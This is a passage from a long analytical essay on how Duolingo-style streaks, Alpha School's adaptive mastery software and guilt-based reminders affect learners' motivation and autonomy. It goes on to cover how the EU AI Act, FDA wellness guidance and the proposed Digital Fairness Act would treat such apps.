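
Personal messages brought in more pupils, but pupils who got streak messages kept coming back for longer. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so both groups did about the same number of exercises, more than twice as many as the pupils who got no messages. It is fairer to compare streak messages with personal messages than with generic ones, because the generic group received messages only once a week. The last column also compares different sets of children, since each kind of message attracted different pupils.

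Among the 1,503 pupils who took a test at the end, those in the streak group scored 0.13 to 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who had received no messages, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. This result is encouraging but shaky. The three message groups did not differ reliably from one another. Only about one pupil in 40 took the test, and streak pupils were more likely to take it (about 3.0%, against 2.3% without messages), so random assignment no longer ensured that the groups being compared were alike. The test-takers looked similar across groups on recorded characteristics, but the groups were too small to rule out sizeable differences. The test also closely matched the exercises.

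Aulagnon and colleagues also looked for signs that broken streaks discouraged pupils. If so, pupils in the streak group should have stayed away for longer stretches than those who got personal messages, and they did not. But no pupil could lose a streak of more than a few weeks, which is far shorter than 650 days.

### When a streak breaks

Khan Academy, a free learning site, dropped its streak feature because it worried that streaks could demotivate people, especially when events outside their control broke them. Laboratory research gives some support to that worry. Across seven studies in *On or Off Track*, Silverman and Barasch (2022) found that people were more likely to continue a behaviour when a log of their own activity highlighted an unbroken streak than when it highlighted a broken one, even if they had done the same amount. The gap was wider when people blamed themselves for the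 break, and narrower when they could repair it.

The idea came from a friend who, according to the University of Delaware, lost interest in an activity because he had forgotten to log it the week before. Silverman and Barasch conclude that keeping a streak becomes a goal in its own right. Research on paid work fits this conclusion. *New article in OBHDP (May 7th, 2025)*, a newsletter from a journal of organisational behaviour, summarises six studies in which people completed more tasks when pay rose with each consecutive one than when they got a higher, steady rate (OBHDP, 2025).

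The seven studies compared unbroken streaks with broken ones, so part of the gap may come from the boost that an unbroken streak gives. They do not show whether someone who loses a streak ends up practising less than if she had never had one, which is the more useful question for a person deciding whether to start a streak.

Duolingo says that losing a streak can feel demotivating, and that fear of losing one may keep people from starting. The freeze helps with both. In the second quarter of 2026, the company ran a one-time "Streak Revival" campaign, which its managers credited with part of that quarter's user growth, according to Pulse 2.0's *Duolingo*. This fits the research on repair, though the company also credited marketing and product changes.

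Users describe feeling anxious even before they lose a streak. In *‘I’m a Duolingo addict!’ The language app you just can’t put down*, the journalist Vassell reports doing lessons in the office bathroom and once in the middle of a date. She deliberately broke a 650-day streak because she found the thought of breaking it by accident too stressful, and later started another. A student who celebrated her 365th day with an owl-shaped cake said there is "a bit of anxiety" when the day is running out and the lesson isn't done.

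These accounts are weak evidence of how common such anxiety is, because Vassell was writing about people who can't stop using the app and had no reason to interview anyone who lost a streak and carried on without distress. Most of her interviewees also say they enjoy their streaks. Still, the accounts show how a long streak can become a burden for some people, which matters because the feature reaches tens of millions of users.

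### Steps instead of the opera

*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes how tracking a goal can go wrong even when nobody is anxious. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen tells of a relative who went on a long European holiday with two old friends, John and Shelley, who both wore Fitbits. They would not go to the opera with her because it didn't involve enough steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their daily goal. Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship, and that the step count was simply clearer than the value of either.

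He calls this value capture, and it happens when three conditions hold:

1. A person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming.
2. The person's surroundings present an explicit version of some value, usually simplified, standardised or turned into a number.
3. That version, unmodified, comes to dominate the person's reasoning in that part of life.

Suppose a woman is learning Spanish to talk to her husband's family, and the app counts how many days in a row she uses it. The first two conditions hold for her and for almost everyone who uses Duolingo, so only the third is in question. It seems to hold for Josh, a sound engineer in Vassell's article who has long considered himself fluent in Portuguese. After 1,786 days, he opens the app only to keep his streak from resetting to zero.

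Josh knows this, but Nguyen also describes a less obvious kind, application capture, in which people still describe their goal as before but judge their progress by the metric. A learner may sincerely say she wants to speak Spanish but think of her streak when she asks herself how it is going. Three years into his own streak, Josh arrived in Brazil and couldn't hold a conversation until he had lived there for three months.

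Nguyen thinks the problem remains even when people consent, because he objects to the values they adopt. He argues that people do best when they adjust their values according to how life goes under them. As a climber, he was miserable chasing harder grades and happier once he started looking for elegant routes. A metric that has to work for millions can't be adjusted this way. Software can count a day with a lesson the same way for everyone, but it can't do this for an evening spent talking to in-laws, and learners have no say in the rule. Nguyen doesn't think value capture is always wrong. People gain convenience and motivation in exchange for values that fit them less well, and he is undecided about whether it also damages their autonomy. He says many people use Duolingo precisely because they want to be captured by its numbers.

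A defender of streaks can reply that a proxy does no harm as long as the person stays in charge of it, and Nguyen agrees. He gives the example of someone who aims for a step count for a few months, then asks whether she feels better in her body and keeps, changes or drops the target. He treats this as controlled use of a proxy, not capture. The Spanish learner could do the same by trying a real conversation every few months. If it goes better each time, the streak is helping her.

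This reply probably applies to a large share of users. Its weakness is that the longer a streak runs, the harder the review becomes. Dropping a ten-day streak takes almost no resolve. Dropping one of 650 days took Vassell some, although the next lesson was worth no more to her Spanish on day 651 than on day 11. Nguyen has also heard many people say that they put on a Fitbit for their health and found years later that they had forgotten the larger goal. Those are his own observations, not a count, so they don't show how many streak-keepers are in charge of their streaks.

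### Whether a guilty lesson is voluntary

In *The voluntariness of persuasive technology*, Smids (2012) proposes judging persuasive technology by whether any outside influence controls the person and whether the person acts intentionally. Smids counts both coercion and manipulation as control, and considers an influence manipulative when people are unaware of it and can't control it.

A learner who responds to the message about being afraid of people who skip their lessons acts intentionally, since she knows what she is doing when she does a lesson. The message contains no threat. The message about the 36-day streak comes closer to a threat, because it points to a loss and the app really will reset the number. But she keeps all the Spanish she has learned, and few people would feel forced to do a lesson to save a 36-day streak. Even a 650-day streak did not control Vassell, who let it end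 on purpose.

Manipulation is harder to rule out. Duolingo's reminders openly appeal to guilt, and their persistence is a well-known internet joke, but knowing how they work doesn't remove the guilt. In *Duo, the Push, and the Bandits*, an engineer's explanation of the algorithm, Vicki says that one reminder makes her feel "super guilty every time". She also expects to ignore it at some point, which suggests that she has the control Smids asks about. Although Duolingo has published its method, a learner can't tell from a reminder that software chose its wording and timing because they had worked on her before.

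A learner can turn off notifications on her phone, so for most adults a lesson done out of guilt passes Smids's test. It does less well under Jacobs's conditions, which require that users know how a technology is trying to influence them. A sentence in the settings explaining the influence would fix this for adults but do little for small children, and Growth Dives points out that the app's age rating starts at four.

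Smids's test applies to one act at a time. Someone could do 650 voluntary lessons and still wish she had spent some of those evenings differently. Nguyen's concept of value capture covers that case because it includes values that people adopt willingly.

### An evening with the in-laws

Duolingo's chief executive, Luis von Ahn, defended the app's reminders when Javed (2026) asked him about "guilt-tripping" in *Duolingo CEO Luis von Ahn on AI, User Motivation*. He said the hardest part of learning alone is staying motivated. He added that people say they want to learn a language and then open Instagram or TikTok, and that getting reasonably good takes hundreds, if not thousands, of hours.

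He is right about motivation, and a learner who has declared a goal may be grateful for the push. But if, as he argues, actions are better evidence than words of what people want, then Josh's actions show that Josh wants the number. The streak is also a poor proxy for time spent practising. Someone who does five minutes every day practises for about 30 hours a year, so she would need ten years to reach 300 hours, even with a perfect streak.

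Duolingo has a business interest in daily use. *Duolingo's soft quarterly revenue outlook overshadows stronger user growth forecast* (Sriram, 2026) reported in August that the company was putting engagement ahead of near-term revenue. In the third quarter, Duolingo set aside $11.4 million for a company-wide bonus that depends on growth in daily users. Barasch has called streaks a "win-win" because they help people do what they set out to do and "that engagement means money for the business" (University of Colorado Boulder, 2023).

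Adaptive features often improve both learning and engagement. Duolingo's engineers found that earlier changes to the app tended to improve one at the expense of the other. Both rose when they introduced Birdbrain, a model that estimates each learner's skill and picks exercises of suitable difficulty. They measured learning by how quickly people moved on to harder material in the app, which is also a proxy, though a much better one than a streak. The podcast Delphina introduces an interview with Duolingo's first learning scientist by saying that long-term learning often needs different signals from engagement.

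The app's interests and the learner's conflict on some days. Suppose the Spanish learner has a 200-day streak when her husband's family comes to dinner, and she speaks Spanish with them for three hours, the best practice she has had all year. At nine o'clock, her phone reminds her that she hasn't done her lesson.

| What she does | Her Spanish | Her streak | Duolingo's daily users |
|---|---|---|---|
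| Stays at the table, with no freeze | Gains most | Falls to 0 | One fewer that day |
| Stays at the table, with a freeze | Gains most | Stays at 200 | One fewer that day |
| Slips away for a two-minute lesson she finds easy | Loses a little conversation | Rises to 201 | Counts her |

Slipping away takes her only a few minutes and hardly matters by itself. It is a smaller version of John and Shelley's choice. The same conflict arises more often, and less visibly, on evenings when she is tired and picks the easiest lesson because it counts as much toward her streak as a hard one. She still gets some practice, and without the streak she might have done none.

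Duolingo could remove much of this conflict by letting learners log a conversation as practice or choose in advance which days they don't want to study. Choosing days off would turn the freeze from something they buy into a limit they set in the app. This might not hurt the company, since it found in its own test that a second freeze brought more people back. Josh's case is harder. A human tutor would have told him some time ago that he no longer needed lessons, but Duolingo has less reason to, because he is one of its daily users and the staff bonus depends on having more of them.

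## Adaptive school software and goals set by others

A child whose school runs on adaptive software usually can't delete it the way an adult who tires of Duolingo can, and she probably didn't choose the goal either. Her parents chose the school, and the school chose the software and the target. In a public school, the district may have chosen all three.

Alpha School, a network of private schools that started in Austin, Texas, leaves most academic teaching to software. Arshad (2026) reports in *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha’s two-hour AI school day* that it has about 1,500 pupils on roughly 50 campuses. Pupils study for two hours a day on an app called TimeBack and spend the rest of the day in workshops. Adults called guides motivate them but don't plan lessons or grade homework. The school promises that pupils will learn twice as fast as their peers.

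### How software decides that a child knows something

Alpha's software uses mastery learning, in which a pupil moves on to a new skill only after showing command of the current one. The software must pick each question and decide when the pupil has answered enough. *2 Hours With AI Versus 6 With Teacher* reports that Alpha's system matches exercises to a pupil's level and tries to keep her success rate between 70% and 95%, so the work is hard but achievable.

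Until recently, Alpha also used IXL, a popular commercial practice program, according to Pershmail's *Alpha School is Built Different*. IXL gives pupils a diagnostic test and recommends skills to start with. Teachers can change these starting points, as the Texas Education Agency notes in its review of IXL's math program.

To decide when a skill is learned, many programs use knowledge tracing, which estimates after each answer how likely it is that the pupil knows the skill. The classic version, Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, allows for lucky guesses and careless slips. Suppose the software starts by giving a pupil a 30% chance of knowing how to add fractions. It assumes that a pupil who doesn't know guesses right 20% of the time, that one who does know slips 10% of the time, and that each question has a 10% chance of teaching her the skill. (These settings are invented.)

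| Her answers so far | Estimated chance that she knows the skill |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Right | 69% |
| Right, right | 92% |
| Right, right, wrong | 63% |
| Right, right, wrong, right | 90% |
| Right, right, wrong, right, right | 98% |

The traditional cutoff is 95%. She passes it after five questions, and would have passed it after three without the mistake.

The same cutoff can be lenient in one program and very strict in another. Meng, Zhang and Lin (2026), in *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models*, applied an 80% cutoff to past records from a US math program. Pupils reached the cutoff in 89% of cases with the Bayesian model and in 11% with a neural network. Unlike the Bayesian model, the neural network estimates the chance that the next answer will be right. In the example above, that chance never goes above 90%, even for a pupil who certainly knows how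 to add fractions, because she still slips, so a 95% cutoff would keep her practicing indefinitely.

Meng and colleagues cite a randomized study of ALEKS, another tutoring program, in which a stricter mastery rule modestly improved how much pupils remembered, though the effect varied by student and subject. But in their own analysis, strict cutoffs sometimes let the strongest pupils advance more than three times as often as the weakest. Some of the weaker pupils may have needed the extra practice, but past records can't show how they would have done if the software had let them move on.

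### Twenty right answers in a row

Some rules count correct answers in a row instead of using the estimate. The length of the required run, say 20, affects how many questions a pupil must answer. If she gets each question right with probability p, she needs an average of (1/pⁿ − 1) ÷ (1 − p) questions to get n right in a row.

| Share of questions she gets right | Average questions for 3 in a row | Average questions for 20 in a row | Chance that her first 20 are all right |
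|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.3 | 36 | 36% |
| 90% | 3.7 | 72 | 12% |
| 80% | 4.8 | 429 | 1% |
| 70% | 6.4 | 4,174 | less than 0.1% |

At half a minute per question, the 90% pupil needs 36 minutes and the 80% pupil needs more than three and a half hours, or seven of Alpha's 30-minute math sessions. This assumes that each pupil's success rate stays the same. Practice should raise it and shorten the time, but a tired or hungry child may get worse. A child who drops from 90% to 80% needs about six times as many questions.

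This rule also clashes with the 70% to 95% band. Software that keeps a pupil in the band deliberately gives her questions she will sometimes get wrong, but a rule requiring 20 correct answers in a row sends her back to zero after each mistake. Alpha has disclosed little about how its software works, so outsiders can't tell how strict its mastery rules are. But any software that combines a difficulty band with a long required run will trap pupils at the bottom of the band.

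Faulty questions have the same effect as slips. 404 Media's *Students Are Being Treated Like Guinea Pigs* reported, based on leaked documents, that Alpha's staff had found some AI-generated lessons did "more harm than good". Alpha disputes the report, according to WFAE's *Investigation finds faulty lesson plans and unhappy students* (2026). If one question in ten had a wrong answer key, a pupil who never made a mistake would score 90% and need an average of 72 questions to get 20 in a row marked right.

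A more forgiving rule could require 18 right answers out of 20. The 90% pupil would then pass on her first set 68% of the time, and the 80% pupil 21% of the time. The stricter rule rarely passes anyone who doesn't know the skill, but a pupil who gets 90% of fraction problems right probably has little to gain from another 50 problems.

### Pupils who never reach mastery

Researchers call it wheel-spinning when a pupil keeps practising a skill without mastering it. They usually define it as failing to get three answers in a row right within the first ten tries. In a study of more than 123,000 homework assignments, about 5% ended in wheel-spinning, and in about another 5% the pupil gave up before the tenth problem (EdSurge, 2019). Giving up is harder in a supervised session than on homework.

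The usual definition of wheel-spinning, failing to get three answers in a row right within ten tries, is rough. By chance alone, about 4% of pupils who get 80% of questions right will fail this test, while about half of those who get only 50% right will pass. In *Early Detection of Wheel Spinning* (2019), Zhang, Huang and colleagues compared this rule with one that waits until another answer would barely change the software's prediction, then checks whether the prediction is high enough. On one set of algebra lessons, the first rule classed 6.6% of cases as wheel-spinning and the second 24.2%. Only 22% of the cases flagged by at least one rule were flagged by both.

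Software can still spot many of these pupils early. After four questions, the most consistent detector found about 64% of the pupils who later wheel-spun by the usual definition, and 77% of its warnings were correct. Nearly all the detectors were close to useless during the first three questions. A detector that used only the share of correct answers did almost as well as the complex ones, so a company doesn't need cameras or a large model for this.

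Since 23% of the warnings were wrong, the software shouldn't react too drastically. Showing a worked example or returning to an easier skill does little harm to a pupil who was about to succeed. *Ten Years of Research on Intelligent Educational Games* (2018) describes a stronger response, a rule for spelling and math programs that identifies most wheel-spinning pupils and stops training them on the task they are stuck on. This spares the child pointless repetition, but someone still has to teach her to add fractions another way.

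It is unclear who would do that at Alpha. Jennifer Gabler, a satisfied parent and former math teacher, told CNN that guides encourage a struggling child to work it out with YouTube links or Google searches, and that staff do not teach academics at all. She thinks there is still a place for a teacher who knows the material. *What if I told you this school had no teachers?*, by CNN's Serfaty, Gaudino and Robertson, also reports Alpha's reply that pupils can see reading specialists and specialists for diverse learners. A parent writes on Alpha School's website that pupils can also book a "coaching call" with the academics team.

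### Complaints, denials and satisfied families

For an October 2025 Wired investigation, Todd Feathers interviewed more than a dozen former employees, students and parents. In a passage reprinted by FlowingData (2025), a statistics blog, former guides told him that software metrics drove the school's educational philosophy. The blog said the school put those metrics ahead of giving a nine-year-old a snack. One mother, Kristine Barrios, said the school had set her child up for failure and that it then felt like "they punished her for failing". According to Arshad, guides and parents also told Wired that students worked late into the night to meet the school's goals.

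Alpha denies these allegations. A spokesperson told The Texas Tribune (2026) and its partner ProPublica that the Wired and CNN reports contained inaccuracies and misleading context. She said Alpha had given Wired documents contradicting the magazine's central claims, but she did not share them with the Tribune or ProPublica because some of the strongest evidence involved children's mental health and personal records. That is a legitimate reason to withhold them, but it means outsiders cannot check either side's account.

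CNN's evidence comes from Alpha's campus in Brownsville, Texas, mostly during the 2023–24 school year. About half a dozen families complained about the teaching model and the anxiety that the software's targets caused. At a town hall in 2023, parents described children staying up late or spending extra hours on the apps, sometimes in tears. In a parents' group chat, some suggested that the school was pushing children into activities they didn't want, on the pretext of building grit. Jessica Lopez said her two daughters met their academic targets but lost their curiosity and focused on the metrics, a change that resembles what Nguyen calls value capture.

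Alpha denies any link between its schools and anxiety. It told CNN that the Brownsville school was using a "confusing and ineffective" mix of home and school learning at the time, and that the program has changed completely since. Gabler, whose three children still attend, says her youngest learned to read very quickly and did extra work at home because she was excited. She also told CNN that improvements to the apps last year had helped reduce stress, which suggests that the software had been causing some of it.

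Gabler's daughter and the children in the town hall complaints all did extra work at home, some out of enthusiasm and others out of anxiety. A log of minutes and correct answers would look the same for both groups. None of these accounts shows how common either experience is. The parent on Alpha's website reports that three of about 20 families who joined the New York campus on its first day have enrolled a second child, but a school is unlikely to publish the account of a family that left.

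### Whether the pupils learn faster

Alpha bases its claim that its pupils learn twice as fast on MAP, a test many American schools use to track progress in subjects such as reading and math. Alpha's pupils outperformed the national average on MAP in 2024–25. But Scientific American's *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?* quotes Andrew McEachin, who helped develop MAP, as saying the scores can't show which school or program caused them. They may reflect which pupils attend. In Krudy and Miller's *Can AI Teach a Day's Lessons in Two Hours?*, Libby Hills, who advises the British government on AI in education, points out that the results are self-reported, cover only part of a school year, and adjust only for pupils' autumn scores.

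The New York Times reviewed Alpha's internal data in October 2026, and Arshad reports that only 42% of pupils had learned twice as fast as their peers in both math and reading. About half of pupils from kindergarten to eighth grade missed the math goal, and about one in five missed the reading goal. Among pupils who started the year at or below the national average in math, 37% met the math goal. A pupil could miss a goal and still learn quickly, for example at 1.8 times the rate of her peers. Piper (2026) is harsher in *Why parents love a school with bogus numbers*, saying that the growth scores aren't real, even though the network is growing fast.

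Results are much worse where Alpha's software has reached poorer pupils. At an Austin charter school that used it, the share of pupils passing state tests rose from 19% to 21%, and the share performing at grade level fell from 10% to zero, according to The Texas Tribune. An Alpha leader had told state officials that 50% to 60% were passing. Alpha had also predicted that 60% of pupils at an affiliated online school in Arizona would be proficient in math after a year, but 10% were. The Austin school was already failing before Alpha arrived, so the software didn't cause its low scores, but it didn't bring the promised improvement either.

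Independent research on adaptive tutoring is more encouraging. In a randomized experiment published in 2025, students in an introductory physics course at Harvard learned either from an AI tutor that their professors had trained or through active learning in class. Median learning gains were more than twice as high with the tutor as in class. A 2025 review of 28 studies with nearly 5,000 school pupils found generally positive effects from AI-driven tutoring, but almost no advantage over tutoring programs that used active learning without AI.

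The Harvard students were adults at a highly selective university, and the tutor supplemented a course taught by their professors. Both professors whom Scientific American interviewed had reservations about Alpha. Kelly Miller uses AI for basic material so she can spend class time on harder work, and sees little point in a school without a relationship between teacher and student. Greg Kestin, the study's lead author, warns that pupils who learn and take tests under similar conditions can develop "brittle knowledge" that they can't apply elsewhere.

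Alpha's learning scientist Carl Hendrick replies that many children don't get good teaching now, because teachers vary so much in quality within a single school, and that improvements to software can reach every classroom at once. This is a serious argument, especially for a child with a poor teacher or none, but it doesn't settle how hard the software should push her.

The target and the two-hour day also conflict. According to Scientific American, Alpha's pupils work for two hours a morning, "or more, if they don't meet their benchmarks". In Houston, where two public schools are testing the software, the superintendent said pupils spent more time on the apps than planned, which cut into other activities. A school can't guarantee both, because some pupils need more than two hours to reach the target. Only a fixed time limit ensures that those pupils have their afternoons for other activities.

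### When a child says stop

Adults usually give legal consent on a child's behalf. IXL's privacy policy does not let children under 13 create an account, and requires a parent's consent before the company knowingly collects their personal information. When a school provides the program, IXL's agreement with the school or district governs the pupil's data. Alpha's co-founder, MacKenzie Price, said in Texas Standard's *AI school offers challenge to public education* that schools should be accountable to the families they serve, and that Alpha shares pupils' data only with parents.

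There are good reasons for others to set a child's learning goals. An eight-year-old can't judge how useful fractions will be to her at 20, and most adults are glad that someone made them learn to read. Jacobs's conditions for acceptable persuasion, such as consent to the goal and easy withdrawal, would rule out nearly all schooling if they had to hold for the child herself.

Parents who agree that their daughter should learn fractions have not agreed to every means of teaching her. Adults can set the goal and still give the child some say in how she spends the next half hour. Bodily needs should take priority over any academic target. A child who is hungry or exhausted, or who needs the toilet, should not have to finish a lesson first, and no school should make food a reward for finishing one. Schools can easily treat these as fixed rules.

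Other refusals are harder to judge, because children also say stop when they are bored or would rather play. One solution is to let a pupil set a skill aside for the day and work on another. She still does her two hours of practice, so a refusal without a good reason does little harm. If she sets aside the same skill three times, a person who can teach it should sit down with her. She could use this option to avoid everything difficult, but an adult would find out by the third time. Alpha already lets pupils choose the order of their topics, according to the parent on its website, which gives them some of this freedom.

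A small child who wants to stop may not say so, and may instead stare at the screen, guess, or leave her desk. *2 Hours With AI Versus 6 With Teacher* reports that Alpha's system tracks guessing, irrelevant input and time away from the computer as possible wasted time, and uses a video camera to judge how engaged pupils are. (European law bans most software that infers pupils' emotions.) Hendrick told Krudy and Miller that the software also notes whether a pupil pauses on a question. A pause can mean that she is thinking, stuck, upset or hungry. If the software treats it only as lost time, the adults may miss that she wants to stop. The same record could prompt a guide to go over and ask her what is wrong.

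The school also has its own interest in the child's progress, because its advertised promise depends on her scores. Lopez told CNN that some children were "so stressed out" while the school held them up as evidence that its model worked. Parents are supposed to protect children from this conflict of interest, and private school parents can withdraw them. But Lopez, who noticed a change in her daughters almost immediately, did not withdraw them until after their second year.

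Leaving is harder for families in public schools. *How Texas Helped a Private School Chain's AI Tool* (Churchill, 2026) reports that at least three Texas districts now use Alpha's tool. According to Arshad, more than 2,600 public school pupils in Texas and South Carolina use the platform. Their parents never chose Alpha and may have no other school nearby. A district that adopts such software could let families opt out, and could keep a teacher in the room with the authority to turn the lesson off, so that children have someone to ask when they need to stop.

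## How the law draws the line

A European school probably could not use a camera to judge how engaged its pupils are, as Alpha's system reportedly does. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that sorts AI systems by risk, bans several uses of AI, three of which matter for adaptive apps: inferring emotions at school or work, manipulating people in ways that harm them, and exploiting certain vulnerable groups. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks one can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

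The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains how it interprets these bans in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. The Commission argues that the bans should be read narrowly because the fines for breaking them are so heavy.

### Emotions at school and at work

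The first ban covers AI that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data in a workplace or an educational institution. Biometric data includes the face, voice, posture, heartbeat and way of typing. The Commission says a school may not use such a system to infer pupils' interest and attention, but may track their eyes during an online exam to catch cheating, as long as the software doesn't also look for anxiety. Software that only counts wild guesses or minutes away from the keyboard uses no biometric data, so the ban doesn't cover it, even if the school treats the count as a measure of motivation.

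The Act classes pain and fatigue as physical states, so under this ban a school could use a camera to detect that a child is exhausted, but not that she is bored or upset.

Whether the ban covers a language app depends on who chose it. An adult may use an app at home that reads her mood from her voice, but the ban applies if a school requires its students to use the same app. The ban is meant to protect people who are in a weak position to refuse.

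The ban has an exception for medical and safety reasons, which the Commission interprets narrowly. Medical use means therapy with a certified medical device, and safety means protecting life and health. Software that looks for burnout or depression among staff is still banned, as is general stress monitoring. An employer may measure stress or poor concentration where a lapse would be dangerous, such as around heavy machinery, but may not reuse the data to judge performance. If a company gives its staff wristbands, the ban covers readings of anxiety but not of fatigue, although the software may derive both from the same heartbeats.

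### Manipulation that causes harm

The ban on manipulation applies only if four conditions hold at once:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The technique materially distorts a person's behaviour, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision so much that they choose something they otherwise would not have.
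4. This causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The first condition already excludes many apps. Recital 12 of the Act leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people. Subtracting 500 calories a day or cutting 15 minutes from a night in bed is probably a rule of that kind. Outsiders can't tell how much of Runna's plan-writing follows such rules.

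According to the European Commission, the ban on manipulative techniques applies even if a system picks them up through reinforcement learning without anyone intending it. This could matter for software that learns which reminders work, since it may learn to use guilt. But the system falls outside the ban if the manipulation is "merely incidental" and the company has taken suitable precautions against harm. The Commission also counts influence that people notice but can't resist, so open pressure can be banned too.

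The guidelines describe a wellbeing chatbot that is meant to support a healthy lifestyle but exploits users' individual vulnerabilities and gets them to adopt unhealthy habits or do dangerous things, such as "engage in excessive sports without rest or drinking water". If some users can be expected to follow advice they would otherwise have ignored, and to suffer serious harm such as a heart attack, the chatbot is illegal even if the provider didn't intend any of this. One reason is that the provider failed to take precautions.

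Lawful persuasion is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people free to decide. The Commission's examples are more permissive than this standard suggests. The Commission accepts a language app that uses subliminal techniques to speed up learning if the app is transparent and the user freely consents. It also accepts a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. Jacobs would call the chatbot manipulative unless the smokers knew about the technique.

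Whether a harm is significant depends on how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort don't count for most adults, though short-lived harms may count if they happen often. Psychological harm can build up slowly. By these criteria, a few weeks of sleepiness from sleep restriction looks much like the discomfort of giving up smoking, but a car crash caused by that sleepiness would be significant harm.

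### Two running apps under the test

Suppose one app openly schedules a run 60% longer than any the runner has done in the past month. She has bone damage she can't feel, and the run ends in a stress fracture. A second app has learned that its user gives in when she is lonely, and it times its messages for those moments without telling her. The table assumes that both apps count as AI systems.

| Condition | Wrong plan, openly presented | Hidden pressure, healthy runner | Hidden pressure, runner with a sore shin |
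|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Distorted decision | No | Probably | Probably |
| Significant harm | Yes, a fracture | No, tired legs | Yes, a fracture |
| Banned by Article 5 | Probably not | No | Probably, if the company could have foreseen the harm |

The first and third runners have the same injury, but only the third has a good case under Article 5, because the ban depends on how the app got her to run. The second runner's app manipulates her just as much as the third's does, but it is legal because she was not injured.

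The first app still carries some legal risk. The Commission excuses AI that presents false information by accident, but mainly where the company has warned users, added safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health. A coaching app that tells an injured runner she has fully recovered might not qualify. But injuries are so hard to predict that a regulator would struggle to show that the company should have foreseen that she would get hurt again.

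The EU's General Product Safety Regulation may fit the first app better. It requires consumer products to be safe in normal and reasonably foreseeable use, whether or not anyone has manipulated the user. The Commission describes it as a safety net that also covers products with AI inside them. That description clearly fits a watch, but less clearly fits an app on its own.

### Age, disability and poverty

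The third ban protects people whose age, disability or social or economic situation makes them easier to exploit. Regulators don't have to show that the system impaired an informed decision, because these groups may be less able to make one. The European Commission's examples include an AI toy that rewards children for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture, and a game that studies each child and times unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. A streak is much milder, since the learner knows what she will get and can earn it in five minutes. The guidelines say the ban isn't aimed at learning apps in general.

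Elisa, the hypothetical calorie-app user with exercise bulimia, would have trouble using this ban. She is an adult, and pressure to look a certain way is not a social or economic situation under the Act. (Loneliness isn't either, though exploiting it can fall under the manipulation ban.) Her illness might count as a disability if it is a long-term impairment that limits her part in society. Even then, a regulator would have to show that the app exploits her illness, even though it gives everyone the same badges. Similarly, the Commission's view is that biased systems don't automatically exploit the people they disadvantage. It is stricter with a company that knows its system discriminates unlawfully and is likely to cause serious harm, but does nothing about it. By analogy, a company would be in a weaker position if it knew its badges were making ill users sicker.

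### Wellness products and medical devices in the United States

American law classifies a product mainly by its intended use. Since 2016, software has not counted as a medical device if it is intended to encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease. For wellness products that aren't software, such as a wristband's hardware, the Food and Drug Administration instead chooses not to enforce its device rules, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026).

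The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance issued on 6 January to replace a 2019 version, explains when the agency will make that choice. A product must be intended only for general wellness and pose a low risk. Claims about fitness, sleep habits or weight loss meet the first condition, but a claim to treat obesity or anorexia does not.

The new version explicitly allows wearables to estimate heart rate variability and relate it to sleep, stress or recovery, a description that closely fits readiness scores. The product must not pierce the skin, replace an authorised device or guide medical treatment, and any number that looks like a clinical one must be validated. The FDA adds that meeting these conditions doesn't show that a product is safe or effective. A company can therefore sell a readiness score without showing the agency that the score measures readiness.

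Training advice gets even less scrutiny. To judge risk, the FDA asks whether a product is invasive, whether it is implanted, and whether its technology could hurt people without specific controls, as lasers can. One of its examples of a product that is not low-risk uses blood tests for lactic acid to suggest ways to improve athletic performance. The FDA cites the needle and the chance of infection as its reasons, but doesn't mention that the suggestions might be too hard for the athlete.

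The same software can fall on either side of the line, depending largely on what its maker claims. The maker of an app that shortens users' time in bed to "improve sleep" has a good argument that it is a wellness product, but a maker who says the app treats insomnia is making a medical claim. Google's promise to prevent overtraining is near the line. It is a fitness claim if it means avoiding excessive training, but overtraining syndrome is a medical diagnosis.

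The rule also limits how useful a warning can be. A wellness product may tell a user that seeing a health professional might help, but may not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or recommend a treatment. If a runner reports shin pain after a sharp increase in distance, the most helpful message would be "You may have a bone stress injury, so stop running and get a scan", but sending it could make the app a medical device. The restriction is reasonable because an app that diagnosed fractures from a watch would often be wrong. Still, a cautious company will probably send the vaguer message, which a determined runner can easily ignore.

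### The Digital Fairness Act

Streaks are more likely to come under the Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026 and the EU has not yet passed. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) noted the next day that the European Parliament and the Council of member states had yet to take positions. The act would apply 12 months after entering into force. It would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices and let the Commission fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some cross-border violations.

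Article 10 of the proposal would ban traders from running an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Existing EU rules on manipulative design have similar wording but cover only online platforms. The new article has no threshold of significant harm, so the messages timed for a runner's lonely evenings might break it even if she came to no harm. The company could reply that going for a run isn't economic behaviour, although renewing a subscription is.

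The proposal would also describe vulnerable consumers more broadly than the AI Act does, by including anyone whose circumstances are grave enough to impair their judgment. Elisa would fit that description more easily.

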